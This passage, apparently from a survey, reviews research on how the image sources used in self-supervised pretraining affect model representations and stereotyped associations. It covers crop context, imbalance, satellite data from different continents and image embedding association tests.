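Another mechanism depends on what surrounds an object. Most methods that compare views take random crops, and two crops of one picture can show different things. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of a living area where one crop contains a couch and another a refrigerator. Training pulls the two embeddings together, although a useful model should tell couches from refrigerators. The problem is smaller on ImageNet, where most pictures have a single object near the center, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing.

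To test this, they trained three models with MoCo v2, a contrastive method. The first was trained on 118,000 whole scenes from COCO, the second on 118,000 single objects cropped from COCO pictures, and the third on a similar number of ImageNet pictures. They then tested all three on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, using both whole pictures and versions cropped to one object. The scores are mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

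| Pretraining images | Whole Pascal pictures | Pascal pictures cropped to one object |
|---|---|---|
| Whole COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Single objects cut from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet sample | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The model trained on whole scenes did best when the surroundings were visible and worst when they were not. It had never trained on tightly cropped pictures, so Purushwalkam and Gupta ran another test on uncropped pictures that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The model trained on single objects was still ahead, by 74.9 to 73.6. That gap is much smaller than the one in the results table, so unfamiliar cropping may explain some of the original result.

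If crops tie objects to their surroundings, an object's embedding will also reflect the settings where people usually photograph it. A clay-pot refrigerator in a courtyard may then end up closer to other courtyards than to other refrigerators. COCO tends to show women and men with different kinds of objects, so matching crops could also bring each group closer to those objects, even without captions. However, Purushwalkam and Gupta tested only objects, not people.

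Another gap in crop matching is that it never pairs two different objects of the same kind. Purushwalkam and Gupta measured how consistently a model's internal features respond to different objects in one category, such as different cars. On a scale where 100 is perfect, MoCo v2 scored 62.5 and a model trained with labels scored 66.1. MoCo v2 was better at recognizing partly hidden objects (84.2 against 80.9), as one would expect from training on crops. Without labels, a model trained on crops has to infer from appearance that a charcoal stove and a steel range are both stoves.

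Crops are still popular because they work well on standard tests. Caron and colleagues found that adding several small crops of each picture raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 4 points for a range of methods. Other kinds of pairs can make a model rely less on an object's surroundings. When Purushwalkam and Gupta trained on video and paired views of the same region as it moved between frames, the score on cropped Pascal pictures rose from 70.9 to 75.9, and the score on whole pictures also rose.

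### Self-supervised and supervised training compared

Self-supervised models are sensitive to imbalance, but models trained with labels may be more so. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) made unbalanced versions of ImageNet, in which the most common category had 250 or 400 times as many pictures as the rarest, and less unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They matched each with a balanced set of the same size. They then trained supervised models and two kinds of self-supervised model, MoCo v2 and SimSiam, on all of these sets.

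Their measure was the share of accuracy lost to imbalance:

(accuracy after balanced pretraining − accuracy after unbalanced pretraining) / accuracy after balanced pretraining

The self-supervised models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised models in every configuration, both with linear probes on the original categories and after fine-tuning to identify birds, cars, pets and aircraft. With a reasonably large number of pictures, though, the supervised models were still more accurate on the original categories.

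Liu and colleagues think the difference arises because labels lead a model to learn only the features that separate the common categories. Suppose gas and electric ranges are common and charcoal stoves are rare, and that ranges vary in how sooty they are. Soot doesn't help separate gas from electric, so supervised training does little to make a model learn it. A self-supervised model may learn it because the pictures differ in it, and soot then helps identify the charcoal stoves. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model with two common classes and one rare one.

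The proof assumes that the feature marking the rare class also varies strongly within the common classes. If nearly all the kitchen ranges in a collection are spotless, the model has little soot to learn from, and the advantage may disappear. This is one reason variety within common categories matters, not only the number of rare images.

These results are compatible with those of Assran and colleagues, who compared balanced with unbalanced batches, not self-supervised with supervised training. The methods also differ. SimSiam has no explicit term that spreads embeddings out, and MoCo v2 usually compares each picture with tens of thousands of stored embeddings from earlier batches, so the makeup of any one batch should matter less. Liu and colleagues did not test SwAV, so their result is weaker evidence about methods that impose clusters of equal size.

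More recent work supports the idea that self-supervised models keep information that no single set of labels would require. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) measured how widely a class's embeddings spread along the line joining its average to another class's average. Across several kinds of self-supervised method, this spread shrank strongly during training, while the class's total spread stayed large. The total includes differences that don't affect the choice between the two classes, such as soot when the choice is between gas and electric.

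They also proved a limit on the error of a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearest average. If the averages are known exactly, the share of a class mistaken for the other is at most

4 × (variance along the line) / (distance between the averages)²

If the standard deviation along the line is a tenth of the distance, at most 4% are wrong. With few labeled examples, the averages are uncertain, and the limit has extra terms that grow with the total spread. The retained information therefore adds little error for a developer with 500 labeled charcoal stoves but may add much more for one with five. The theory assumes balanced classes in the final task, and the work does not test whether the spread shrinks as much for kinds of image that were rare in pretraining.

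### Gaps that remain with balanced data

Equal numbers of each kind of image don't guarantee equal accuracy, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose background color nearly always matched the digit. Its embeddings grouped the pictures by color rather than digit, even though the labels were the digits.

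Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked what happens when one group is easier to learn than another. They trained a separate model on each group and took the difference in accuracy as the expected gap. Then they trained one model on equal numbers from both groups and measured the gap again. The ratio of the second gap to the first shows whether joint training amplifies the difference.

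On groups built from pairs of CIFAR-100 categories, the ratio was 1.19 (± 0.12) for ResNet-18, a standard network, so an expected gap of 10 points would become about 12. For LeNet, a much simpler network, the ratio was 0.84, but its overall accuracy was poor. Widening ResNet-18 brought the ratio down almost to 1, which fits the idea that limited capacity hurts the harder group. Stopping training early raised the ratio, which peaked at around 1.2 at that stage.

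The same happened with real groups. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces in FairFace, with equal numbers for each racial label and the same mix of ages. Accuracy was lowest for faces labeled Black, and the gap with each other group was wider than expected from separate training in all but one comparison. They also trained a simple classifier on frozen ImageNet features to name objects in Dollar Street, with equal numbers of pictures from each income quarter. The gaps between the poorest homes and the others were again wider than expected. This result is less certain because the mix of objects differed between income groups, and the ImageNet features may already have worked better for richer homes.

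The two studies measured different things, so self-supervised training can lose less accuracy to imbalance and still leave a large gap between kinds of image. Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-supervised model pretrained on equal numbers of steel ranges and charcoal stoves recognizes 80% of the ranges and 60% of the stoves. After pretraining on a collection with few charcoal stoves, it recognizes 81% and 57%. Its average falls from 70% to 69%, which Liu and colleagues would count as a small loss. But the gap is now 24 points, and 20 of those points were already there when the data were balanced.

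Bell and Sagun's classifiers all learned from labels, so their ratios can't be applied directly to self-supervised pretraining. The ratios are still relevant to the linear probing or fine-tuning that follows, which also uses labels. In the Dollar Street test, the gap widened when a single layer was trained on all the income groups together, even though the backbone was frozen.

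## Experiments that change the image source

Researchers can test how an image source affects a model by training the same network with the same method on the same number of images from each of two sources, then giving both models the same tests. Any difference in the scores comes from the images, apart from random variation between training runs.

Comparisons of published models rarely isolate the effect of image source, because source, size and method differ together. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) lists the original settings of well-known models, including DINOv2, which had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 142 million images, and MAE, which had 304 million parameters and trained on 1.28 million. Meta's SEER differs from its ImageNet-trained baseline in both source and size. The DINOv3 team compared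 several sets of images under one method, but the raw, clustered and retrieved sets all came from Instagram, so the comparison tested selection rather than source.

Englert and Dubbelman varied the method rather than the image source, training several self-supervised methods on one video collection for the same number of steps. The DINOv2-style method had the strongest results overall.

### Objects, scenes and wildlife

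In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR with the same network, ResNet-50, on a million images from each of four collections: ImageNet, Places365 (scenes), iNat21 (plants and animals photographed by iNaturalist users) and GLC20 (overhead images). They then trained linear probes to identify the categories in each collection. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for GLC20, where they are mean average precision.

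| One million pretraining images from | Wildlife test | ImageNet test | Scene test | Overhead test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21 (wildlife) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| GLC20 (overhead) | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |

On each test, the model pretrained on the same kind of image did best, but its lead varied a lot. Wildlife pretraining beat the next best source by 12 points on the wildlife test, while scene pretraining beat ImageNet by only 1.5 points on the scene test. Cole and colleagues suggest that ImageNet did well on the other tests because some of its categories resemble the animals and scenes in those collections.

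In some tasks, training on more images can make up for not having the kind of images being tested. A model trained on 250,000 scene pictures scored 48.5% on the scene test, almost the same as one trained on a million ImageNet pictures. But on the wildlife test, a model trained on 250,000 wildlife pictures scored 45.1%, well above the 37.3% for one trained on a million ImageNet pictures. Telling apart 10,000 species probably depends on details that are of little use in training on ImageNet.

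Shrinking the pretraining set also reduces accuracy more when the set is already small. Halving it from a million to 500,000 images lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but a model trained on 50,000 images was often more than ten points behind one trained on 250,000.

These figures come from shrinking a whole collection. In a web collection, a scarce kind of image sits among many others, and another of Cole and colleagues' experiments is closer to that situation. They kept 250,000 wildlife pictures and mixed in other images, which gave these scores on the wildlife test:

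| Pretraining images | Wildlife share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 wildlife | 100% | 45.1 |
| The same plus 250,000 ImageNet | 50% | 44.4 |
| The same plus 250,000 scenes | 50% | 42.8 |
| The same plus 250,000 from each of the other three sources | 25% | 41.0 |

Accuracy fell as the share of wildlife pictures fell, even though their number stayed the same. Cole and colleagues suspect that varied images make SimCLR's task too easy, because a model can tell a frog from a satellite view without learning anything about frogs. If this holds more widely, adding millions of unrelated pictures to a collection could make a model slightly worse at representing the few charcoal stoves in it. But the experiment used one contrastive method and at most a million images, and Cole and colleagues warn that much larger models and datasets may behave differently.

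Pretraining on the right kind of image doesn't guarantee that a model learns fine distinctions. The wildlife model scored 49.3% on its own test, while a network trained with labels scored 79.1%. The two did about equally well at the coarsest level, such as telling plants from animals, but the gap grew toward the level of species. Telling a charcoal stove from a gas one is also a fine distinction, so a model pretrained without labels may struggle with it too.

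Image quality also varies between sources. Cole and colleagues blurred ImageNet's pretraining pictures by halving their resolution and enlarging them again, then tested on clean pictures. SimCLR lost about 15 points, and about 34 when they cut the resolution to a quarter. Heavy JPEG compression and speckled noise did much less harm. If most pictures of a region come from cheap cameras or survive online only as thumbnails, a model could represent that region badly even if it trains on many of them.

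### How people photograph a thing

Van Horn, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections*, report a result that seems to contradict the home advantage. They compared SimCLR models pretrained on ImageNet and on the full iNat21 collection by training a simple classifier on each model's frozen embeddings to name the bird species in CUB, a standard bird test. The ImageNet model scored 44.5% and the iNat21 model 36.5%, even though iNat21 has 414,847 training pictures of birds from 1,486 species and ImageNet has about 60,000 from 60 species.

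This comparison changes more than the image source. Van Horn and colleagues used ImageNet models released by the methods' developers but trained the wildlife models themselves, and the full iNat21 has 2.7 million images, about twice as many as ImageNet. The extra images should have favored the wildlife model, so dataset size doesn't explain its lower score, but differences in training might.

The iNat21 pictures did contain the necessary information, since a network trained on them with species labels scored 86.2% on CUB, against 65.0% for one trained on ImageNet with labels. Van Horn and colleagues think the self-supervised models failed because the birds are small in the frame. About half of the birds in ImageNet and CUB fill more than 40% of the picture, while half of those in an earlier iNaturalist collection fill less than 7%. Two random crops of such a picture may show only leaves,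 so matching them teaches the model about leaves.

The two results are compatible, because the wildlife model won by 12 points on the iNat21 test, where the animals are presumably just as small. The kind of image depends on how people photograph a thing as well as what the thing is. A crop-matching model might learn little about charcoal stoves even from many pictures of them if the stove is always a small, dark shape at the edge of a room.

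A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 241,000 images each from ImageNet, COCO, a web crawl and Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. They trained the same network architecture on each set with several self-supervised methods, which let them see whether the effect of the source depended on the method. They tested the networks on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a cabinet, and on outlining objects in pictures.

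DINO and iBOT, a related method that adds masked prediction, were the best methods overall, usually when trained on ImageNet. Both did much worse on most tests after training on COCO, whose pictures contain 7.3 labeled objects on average, compared with 1.7 in ImageNet. Models that were better at picking out objects also tended to do better on the robot tasks (a correlation of 0.72). But training on COCO helped iBOT label the parts of a scene, a test that also uses crowded pictures. When Wen and colleagues moved to sets of over a million images, MAE improved while DINO and iBOT got worse at the robot tasks. A ranking of image sources made with one method at one dataset size may therefore not hold for another.

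### Pretraining without people

PASS is an extreme case of scarcity because it contains no people. Asano and colleagues compared it with ImageNet, a version of ImageNet from which they had removed people, and the scene collection Places205. They trained the same network with MoCo v2 for 200 passes through each dataset. PASS is about 12% larger than ImageNet, so its model trained for more steps, but the two setups are otherwise closely matched.

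Neither source was consistently better on other tasks. With linear probes, the PASS model scored higher on scenes (52.8% against 50.1%) and dried plant specimens (46.5% against 42.3%), slightly lower on flowers (89.2% against 90.2%), and much lower on ImageNet's own categories (59.5% against 67.5%).

Asano and colleagues also tested how much of that eight-point gap came from the mix of categories. They returned to the Flickr pictures they had drawn PASS from and used a classifier to select 1.28 million that roughly matched ImageNet's mix. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 62.4%, closing a little over a third of the gap, while accuracy on scenes fell to 51.5%. Part of the remaining gap may exist because researchers have tuned their methods for years on ImageNet, where one object usually fills the frame. For example, allowing smaller crops raised the PASS model's scores on nearly every test.

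For the tasks about people, Asano and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labeled COCO pictures. One task was to detect people, and the other, dense pose estimation, was to match the pixels of a person to points on a model of the body. The scores are average precision:

| Pretraining images | Detecting people | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet without people | 55.4 | 64.8 |
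| PASS | 55.5 | 64.9 |

Leaving out pictures of people made almost no difference. The models learned about people during fine-tuning, and the general features, such as edges, textures and shapes, that they had learned from other pictures were evidently enough to start from.

Results with frozen embeddings are less clear. On Pascal VOC, where people are one of many categories, a classifier trained on 16 examples per category scored 70.3 with PASS embeddings and 76.1 with ImageNet embeddings. Asano and colleagues attribute part of this gap to overlap between Pascal's and ImageNet's categories. When they instead pretrained on a similar Flickr sample in which 57% of pictures contained people, the Pascal score with four examples per category rose from 57.6 to 59.8. This small gain could come from people or from the things that appear around them, since the score covers all categories together.

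The detection scores also average over everybody in the test pictures. A model that detected light-skinned people slightly better and dark-skinned people slightly worse could get the same 55.5. A PASS model learns about people only from the fine-tuning images, so it could pick up COCO's tendency to show men larger than women. Asano and colleagues say that PASS can't be used to learn models of people without other data.

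Developers of models for tasks about people have mostly done the opposite and pretrained on pictures of people. *HAP* (2023) reports that pretraining on about 500,000 such pictures beat an MAE model pretrained on ImageNet, but the training method was also different, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. *Sapiens2* (2026) filtered about four billion web images down to about one billion pictures of people. At least one person in each picture had to measure 384 pixels or more on the short side. The paper balanced the set by pose, viewpoint, clothing, scene and lighting, among other things, but doesn't list skin tone, age or region. In COCO, people with darker skin tended to be smaller in the frame. If the same is true of the web, the size rule would exclude them more often.

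### Web images and reading

Some of these patterns change at the scale of billions of images. Fan and colleagues compared Web-DINO, their DINO-type models with one to three billion parameters trained on two billion web images, with models of the same sizes trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet models did worse on every measure, including recognition of ImageNet's own categories, and did not improve with size. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, which used a million images per source, the models trained on each source had done best on that source's own test.

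This comparison changes both the image source and the dataset size. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so 300 passes through it give about 384 million views, compared with two billion for the web models. The web images may have helped because they were more varied or because there were far more of them, and this comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Web images often contain writing, such as signs, labels and diagrams. In a second, more controlled experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether these images teach models to read. They filtered the collection using a small model that processes images and text. The "light" filter kept the 50.3% of images that contained any text, and the "heavy" filter kept only the 1.3% (about 26 million) that showed charts, tables or documents. They then trained three two-billion-parameter models with the same method for two billion image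 views each, so each image in the heavily filtered set appeared about 77 times.

To test the models, they connected each frozen backbone to a language model and asked questions about pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining images | Text and charts | General | Knowledge | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web images | 26.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
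| Any text (50.3%) | 33.2 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 40.4 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

On chart questions alone, accuracy doubled from 23.3% to 47.5% with the heavy filter. Accuracy on the other question groups changed much less, and the largest loss was 2.1 points, on general questions. The model trained on the heavily filtered images used no captions, but it scored 40.4% on text and chart questions, compared with 36.1% for an image-caption model of the same size trained on the full collection.

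The model trained on all the images had seen the same 26 million charts and documents, but only once each and among 75 times as many other pictures. Their position resembles that of the wildlife pictures in Cole and colleagues' mixtures, although here the number of views per image also changed. More training also helped. As Fan and colleagues increased the views of a seven-billion-parameter model from one to eight billion, its scores on text and charts kept rising, while those for the other kinds of question leveled off. After eight billion unfiltered views, it scored 39.4% on text and charts, slightly below the smaller model that had trained on charts and documents for a quarter as long. More training can therefore make up for some scarcity, but concentrating the images did so with far less training.

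Reading may be an unusually favorable case because documents look much alike wherever they come from, and the filter could recognize them easily. Rare household objects are harder to find automatically, and there is no ready-made set of questions to test whether a model has learned them.

### Satellite images from different continents

Satellites photograph the whole planet in the same way, so researchers can choose how many pictures come from each place. But in web photographs, location is tied to who owns a camera and what they upload.

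Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, built seven pretraining sets of 700,000 satellite images. Six came from one continent each, and the seventh drew equally on all six. They trained the same masked autoencoder on each set and tested the frozen embeddings on several tasks, with fewer than 5,000 labeled examples per task. On a worldwide test of recognizing types of site, the scores were:

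| Pretraining images from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Europe | 33% |
| North America | 32% |
| South America | 27% |
| Asia | 27% |
| All six continents equally | 23% |
| Oceania | 23% |
| Africa | 15% |
| No pretraining | 12% |

The Europe-only set also gave the best results on the other worldwide tasks, which included estimating population and mapping land cover. On the site test, the balanced set did slightly worse than the average of the six single-continent sets (26%).

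Kaur and colleagues also tested each continent separately. Pretraining on local images beat pretraining on European images only for North America. On African sites, the model pretrained on African images did worse than the one pretrained on European images. Every model scored highest on African sites and lowest on European ones, but each continent's test used its own 20 most common types of site, so scores aren't comparable between continents.

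To explain the ranking, they measured how varied the pixel values were within each picture. For each color band, including bands invisible to the eye, they sorted the pixel values into 100 ranges and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels in range k. Entropy is zero if all the pixels fall into one range and highest if they are spread evenly across the ranges. Kaur and colleagues averaged it over bands and pictures and got 2.46 for Europe, 2.30 for Asia, 2.13 for Oceania and 1.61 for Africa. Across ten pretraining sets, this average had a correlation of 0.84 with performance, while an even spread over continents had a correlation of 0.42, which was not statistically significant. With only ten sets, even the stronger correlation is uncertain.

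A masked autoencoder can fill in a hidden patch of uniform land without learning much, so adding more uniform pictures from an under-represented place may do little to help the model there. The finding shouldn't transfer directly to household photographs, because those from under-represented places are not known to be more uniform. But it does suggest that the number of pictures per country can be a poor guide to how much a model learns from them.

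An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It compared globally balanced samples with samples taken only from forests or only from around large cities. In identifying ecological zones in North America, a model pretrained on a uniform global sample had an F1 score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the city sample it scored 0.61, the same as with no pretraining. But that model receives only latitude and longitude as input for the task, so it must train on a region to represent it well. On a second task, telling cropland from other land, a different model scored almost the same with the city sample as with the global one. Neither model was the kind of masked image autoencoder that Kaur and colleagues used, so both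 studies could be right about their own models.

The amount of labeled data affected the result in both studies. Purohit and colleagues found that the differences between samples shrank greatly with thousands of labeled examples. Kaur and colleagues still found a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst sets after fine-tuning on 700,000 labeled images.

### Results for groups of people and places

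Both satellite studies report results by continent, whereas most experiments that swap sources of ordinary photographs report one score per task or per category of object. A model pretrained on PASS and one pretrained on ImageNet scored equally at detecting people, but those scores don't show whether the two models were equally good at detecting women, children or people with dark skin.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares image-caption models trained on unfiltered web data with models trained on data that had passed a CLIP-based quality filter. In all five settings, the filter lowered the average error on standard Western classification tests by 0.9 to 3.4 points, but raised it by 1.5 to 6.2 points on Dollar Street and by 2.1 to 6.1 points on GeoDE, a collection of household objects from six world regions.

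A developer who looked only at the Western tests would always have chosen the filtered data. Filtering also discards images, so the datasets may have differed in the number of distinct images as well as in quality. The models learned from captions, so the result is only indirect evidence about image-only models.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studies social bias by comparing existing image-caption models, not through a controlled swap of the image source. It fits a regression to 3,406 bias measurements and finds that the choice of pretraining data predicts the bias. The regression adjusts for differences such as network type, but the models' developers chose the data, network and training budget together, so other choices may explain part of the pattern.

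For image-only models, researchers could collect part of the missing evidence without any new pretraining. Asano and colleagues released the models they trained on PASS, and ImageNet models trained with the same method are available. Researchers could freeze both sets of models, train linear probes on household objects and compare accuracy across the income groups in Dollar Street.

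## Tests for stereotyped associations in trained models

Researchers also test the embeddings of trained models for stereotyped associations, because auditing an image collection can't show whether a model has learned the stereotypes in it.

### From reaction times to embeddings

The standard test for image models comes from social psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers and pleasant things share a response key than when insects and pleasant things do. The difference in speed measures how much more strongly they associate flowers than insects with pleasantness.

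In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings, replacing people's reaction times with the similarity between embeddings. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, extended the method to images with the Image Embedding Association Test. It needs no labels or captions, so it works on image-only models.

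Each test uses four sets of pictures. Two show the groups to compare, such as men and women, and two show the ideas to compare them with, such as career and family. Steed and Caliskan mostly reused the psychologists' pictures where there were any. Otherwise they searched Google Images for each word on the psychologists' lists and kept about five results per word, avoiding cartoons, text and busy backgrounds. Pictures of families had to show equal numbers of men and women. They used 55 pictures of things such as babies, beaches and sunsets for "pleasant", and 55 of things such as jails, coffins and vomit for "unpleasant".

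### The calculation

The test compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For a picture w and two sets of idea pictures A and B, the first step is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

A positive s means that the picture lies closer to A. Here is an example with invented similarities for three men and three women:

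| Picture | Mean similarity to career pictures | Mean similarity to family pictures | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Man 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Man 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Woman 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Woman 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Woman 3 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The effect size d compares the two groups, X (men) and Y (women):

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

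The men average 0.06, the women average 0, and the standard deviation of all six values is 0.0443, so d is about 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest possible d is 2.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the six pictures, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and counts the splits with a larger gap than the real one. Of the 20 splits, only the one that swaps Man 3 with Woman 1 has a larger gap, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Some researchers also count ties, which here would give 0.10. The test is one-sided, so a strong association in the opposite direction gets a p-value near 1 and does not count as significant.

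### What one number hides

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, d measures how cleanly two groups separate, not how far apart they are. If every s in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.35. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that d is always 2 or −2 when each group has one word, however small the difference. They made "door" come out as more male than "curtain" by using the words "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female by switching to "woman" and "man".

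*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that d can be zero even when the embeddings contain associations. For example, if "secretary" and "engineer" lean toward "he" by the same amount, the difference between them is zero.

*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) deals with some of this by reporting results at three levels: the usual d, a separate effect size for each group, and the average similarities with their spread. In the invented example, the separate effect sizes would show that the men lean toward career and the women lean neither way, whereas a d of 1.35 alone might suggest that the women lean toward family.

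The method was also tested on CLIP, an image-caption model, using Steed and Caliskan's pictures of people and written words for the concepts. The gender–career test gave an effect size (d) of 0.46, but the pictures of men and of women were both closer to the career words. The test of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words gave a d of 1.05 in favor of White people, which changed to −1.20 when "a picture that brings to mind" was added before each word. Both groups were closer to the unpleasant words with or without the added phrase, and all the average similarities were between 0.14 and 0.18.

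Wolfe and colleagues have not published such a breakdown for image-only models, so the results below are single values of d.

### Results on two ImageNet models

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on two models trained on ImageNet without labels: SimCLRv2, a contrastive model, and iGPT, which treats an image as a sequence of pixels and learns to predict the next one. The table shows nine of the tests, with an asterisk where p was below 0.1.

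| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34* | 1.69* |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86* | 1.38* |
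| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| White people pleasant, Black people unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Young people pleasant, old people unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

In 8 of the 15 tests, at least one model had a significant association in the same direction as people's. One of the eight compares flowers with insects, and two are versions of the same weapons test, one with older objects and one with newer ones, so the eight cover six social stereotypes.

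Thirteen of the 30 results were significant at a threshold of 0.1, where chance alone would produce about three. Seven of those had p below 0.01, where chance would produce fewer than one. Steed and Caliskan also divided the pictures from the flower test at random 1,000 times. About 10.3% of the random divisions had p below 0.1 and 1.2% had p below 0.01, close to the 10% and 1% expected if the p-values are sound.

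The choice of pictures is a bigger threat to these results than chance. The disability test compared one set of only four pictures with another set of four. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight items in every set, and nine of the 15 tests fall short, including those on skin tone and weapons. Of the six tests that meet the minimum, five had a significant result in at least one model. The general finding therefore holds without the nine smaller tests, but the skin tone and weapons results are less certain.

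Steed and Caliskan's follow-up shows how much the results can change with new pictures. For tests that combine race and gender, they collected 20 pictures each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and ran the tests on iGPT. With 40 White and 40 Black people, the pleasantness test gave a d of 1.16 in favor of White people, compared with −0.62 in the six-picture version. The gender–science association fell from 0.44 to 0.00, while gender–career rose from 0.62 to 0.81. Black men were closer to career and White men to family (0.89), which does not fit the usual stereotype. The permutation test can't detect this sensitivity because it only reshuffles the pictures at hand, so a low p-value means that those pictures differ, not that another set would.

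The flower test, meant to check that the method works, is easier to pass than it looks. The pleasant pictures include flowers and the unpleasant ones include roaches, so a model could pass by matching flowers with flowers.

These tests can confirm a stereotype but can't prove its absence, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out, so a result that is not significant is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Steed and Caliskan took the iGPT results in the table from a middle layer, whose embeddings work best for recognizing objects. In the final layer, which predicts the next pixel, only 2 of the 15 tests were significant, and the weapons result changed from 0.86 to −1.64. They then cropped ten computer-generated portraits below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. It gave the women a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of completions,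 and gave the men a suit or other career clothing in 42.5%. Ten faces is a small sample, but the completions differed clearly by gender even though few of the final-layer tests were significant.

Steed and Caliskan point to Open Images, where women appear more often in homes and hotels, and men more often at industrial and construction sites. A similar pattern in ImageNet could explain the gender–career result, but they didn't trace any association to particular ImageNet pictures.

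### Eleven ways to train on the same pictures

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared 11 self-supervised models that shared the ResNet-50 network and ImageNet but used different training tasks, including clustering, contrastive learning and puzzles such as predicting a picture's rotation. Because the models were trained on the same pictures, differences in their associations would show that the pictures alone do not determine them. Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 tests on each model and counted an association as present when p fell below a threshold.

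At a p-value threshold of 0.01, chance would produce an average of 0.4 associations per model. The rotation model had none, ODC, a clustering model, had two, and the contrastive models had between 8 and 12. When Sirotkin and colleagues compared five contrastive models with five others, a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.045, which is fairly weak evidence of a difference. They suggest that a contrastive objective pulls together pictures that happen to look alike, which strengthens accidental links between a group and an idea.

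The models also differed in training length, from 70 to 440 passes through ImageNet. ODC trained the longest but showed few associations, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Accuracy doesn't explain it either, since a model that learned to guess the relative position of two image patches was among the least accurate on ImageNet (49%) but had one of the highest counts of associations.

A more serious problem is that Sirotkin and colleagues also found many apparent biases in an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. For 13 of these biases, they scrambled the pixels of the images in both target sets, leaving only the mix of colors and brightness. Eleven of the 13 associations remained.

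Brightness probably explains many of the stereotyped associations. Pictures of pleasant things and pictures of light skin both tend to be bright, while pictures of unpleasant things tend to be dark. The models' early layers, which respond mainly to simple features, had much the same associations whatever the training method, and most of these concerned race. The associations differed more between models in deeper layers.

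An untrained network is useful as a baseline. If it scores 0.9 on the skin tone test, a trained model's score of 1.0 is little evidence that training taught it anything about skin tone. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021), which applied the tests to object detectors, instead sets aside the untrained network's scores as impossible to interpret. It also warns that most image sets have fewer than ten pictures.

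### Opposite associations from the same kind of data

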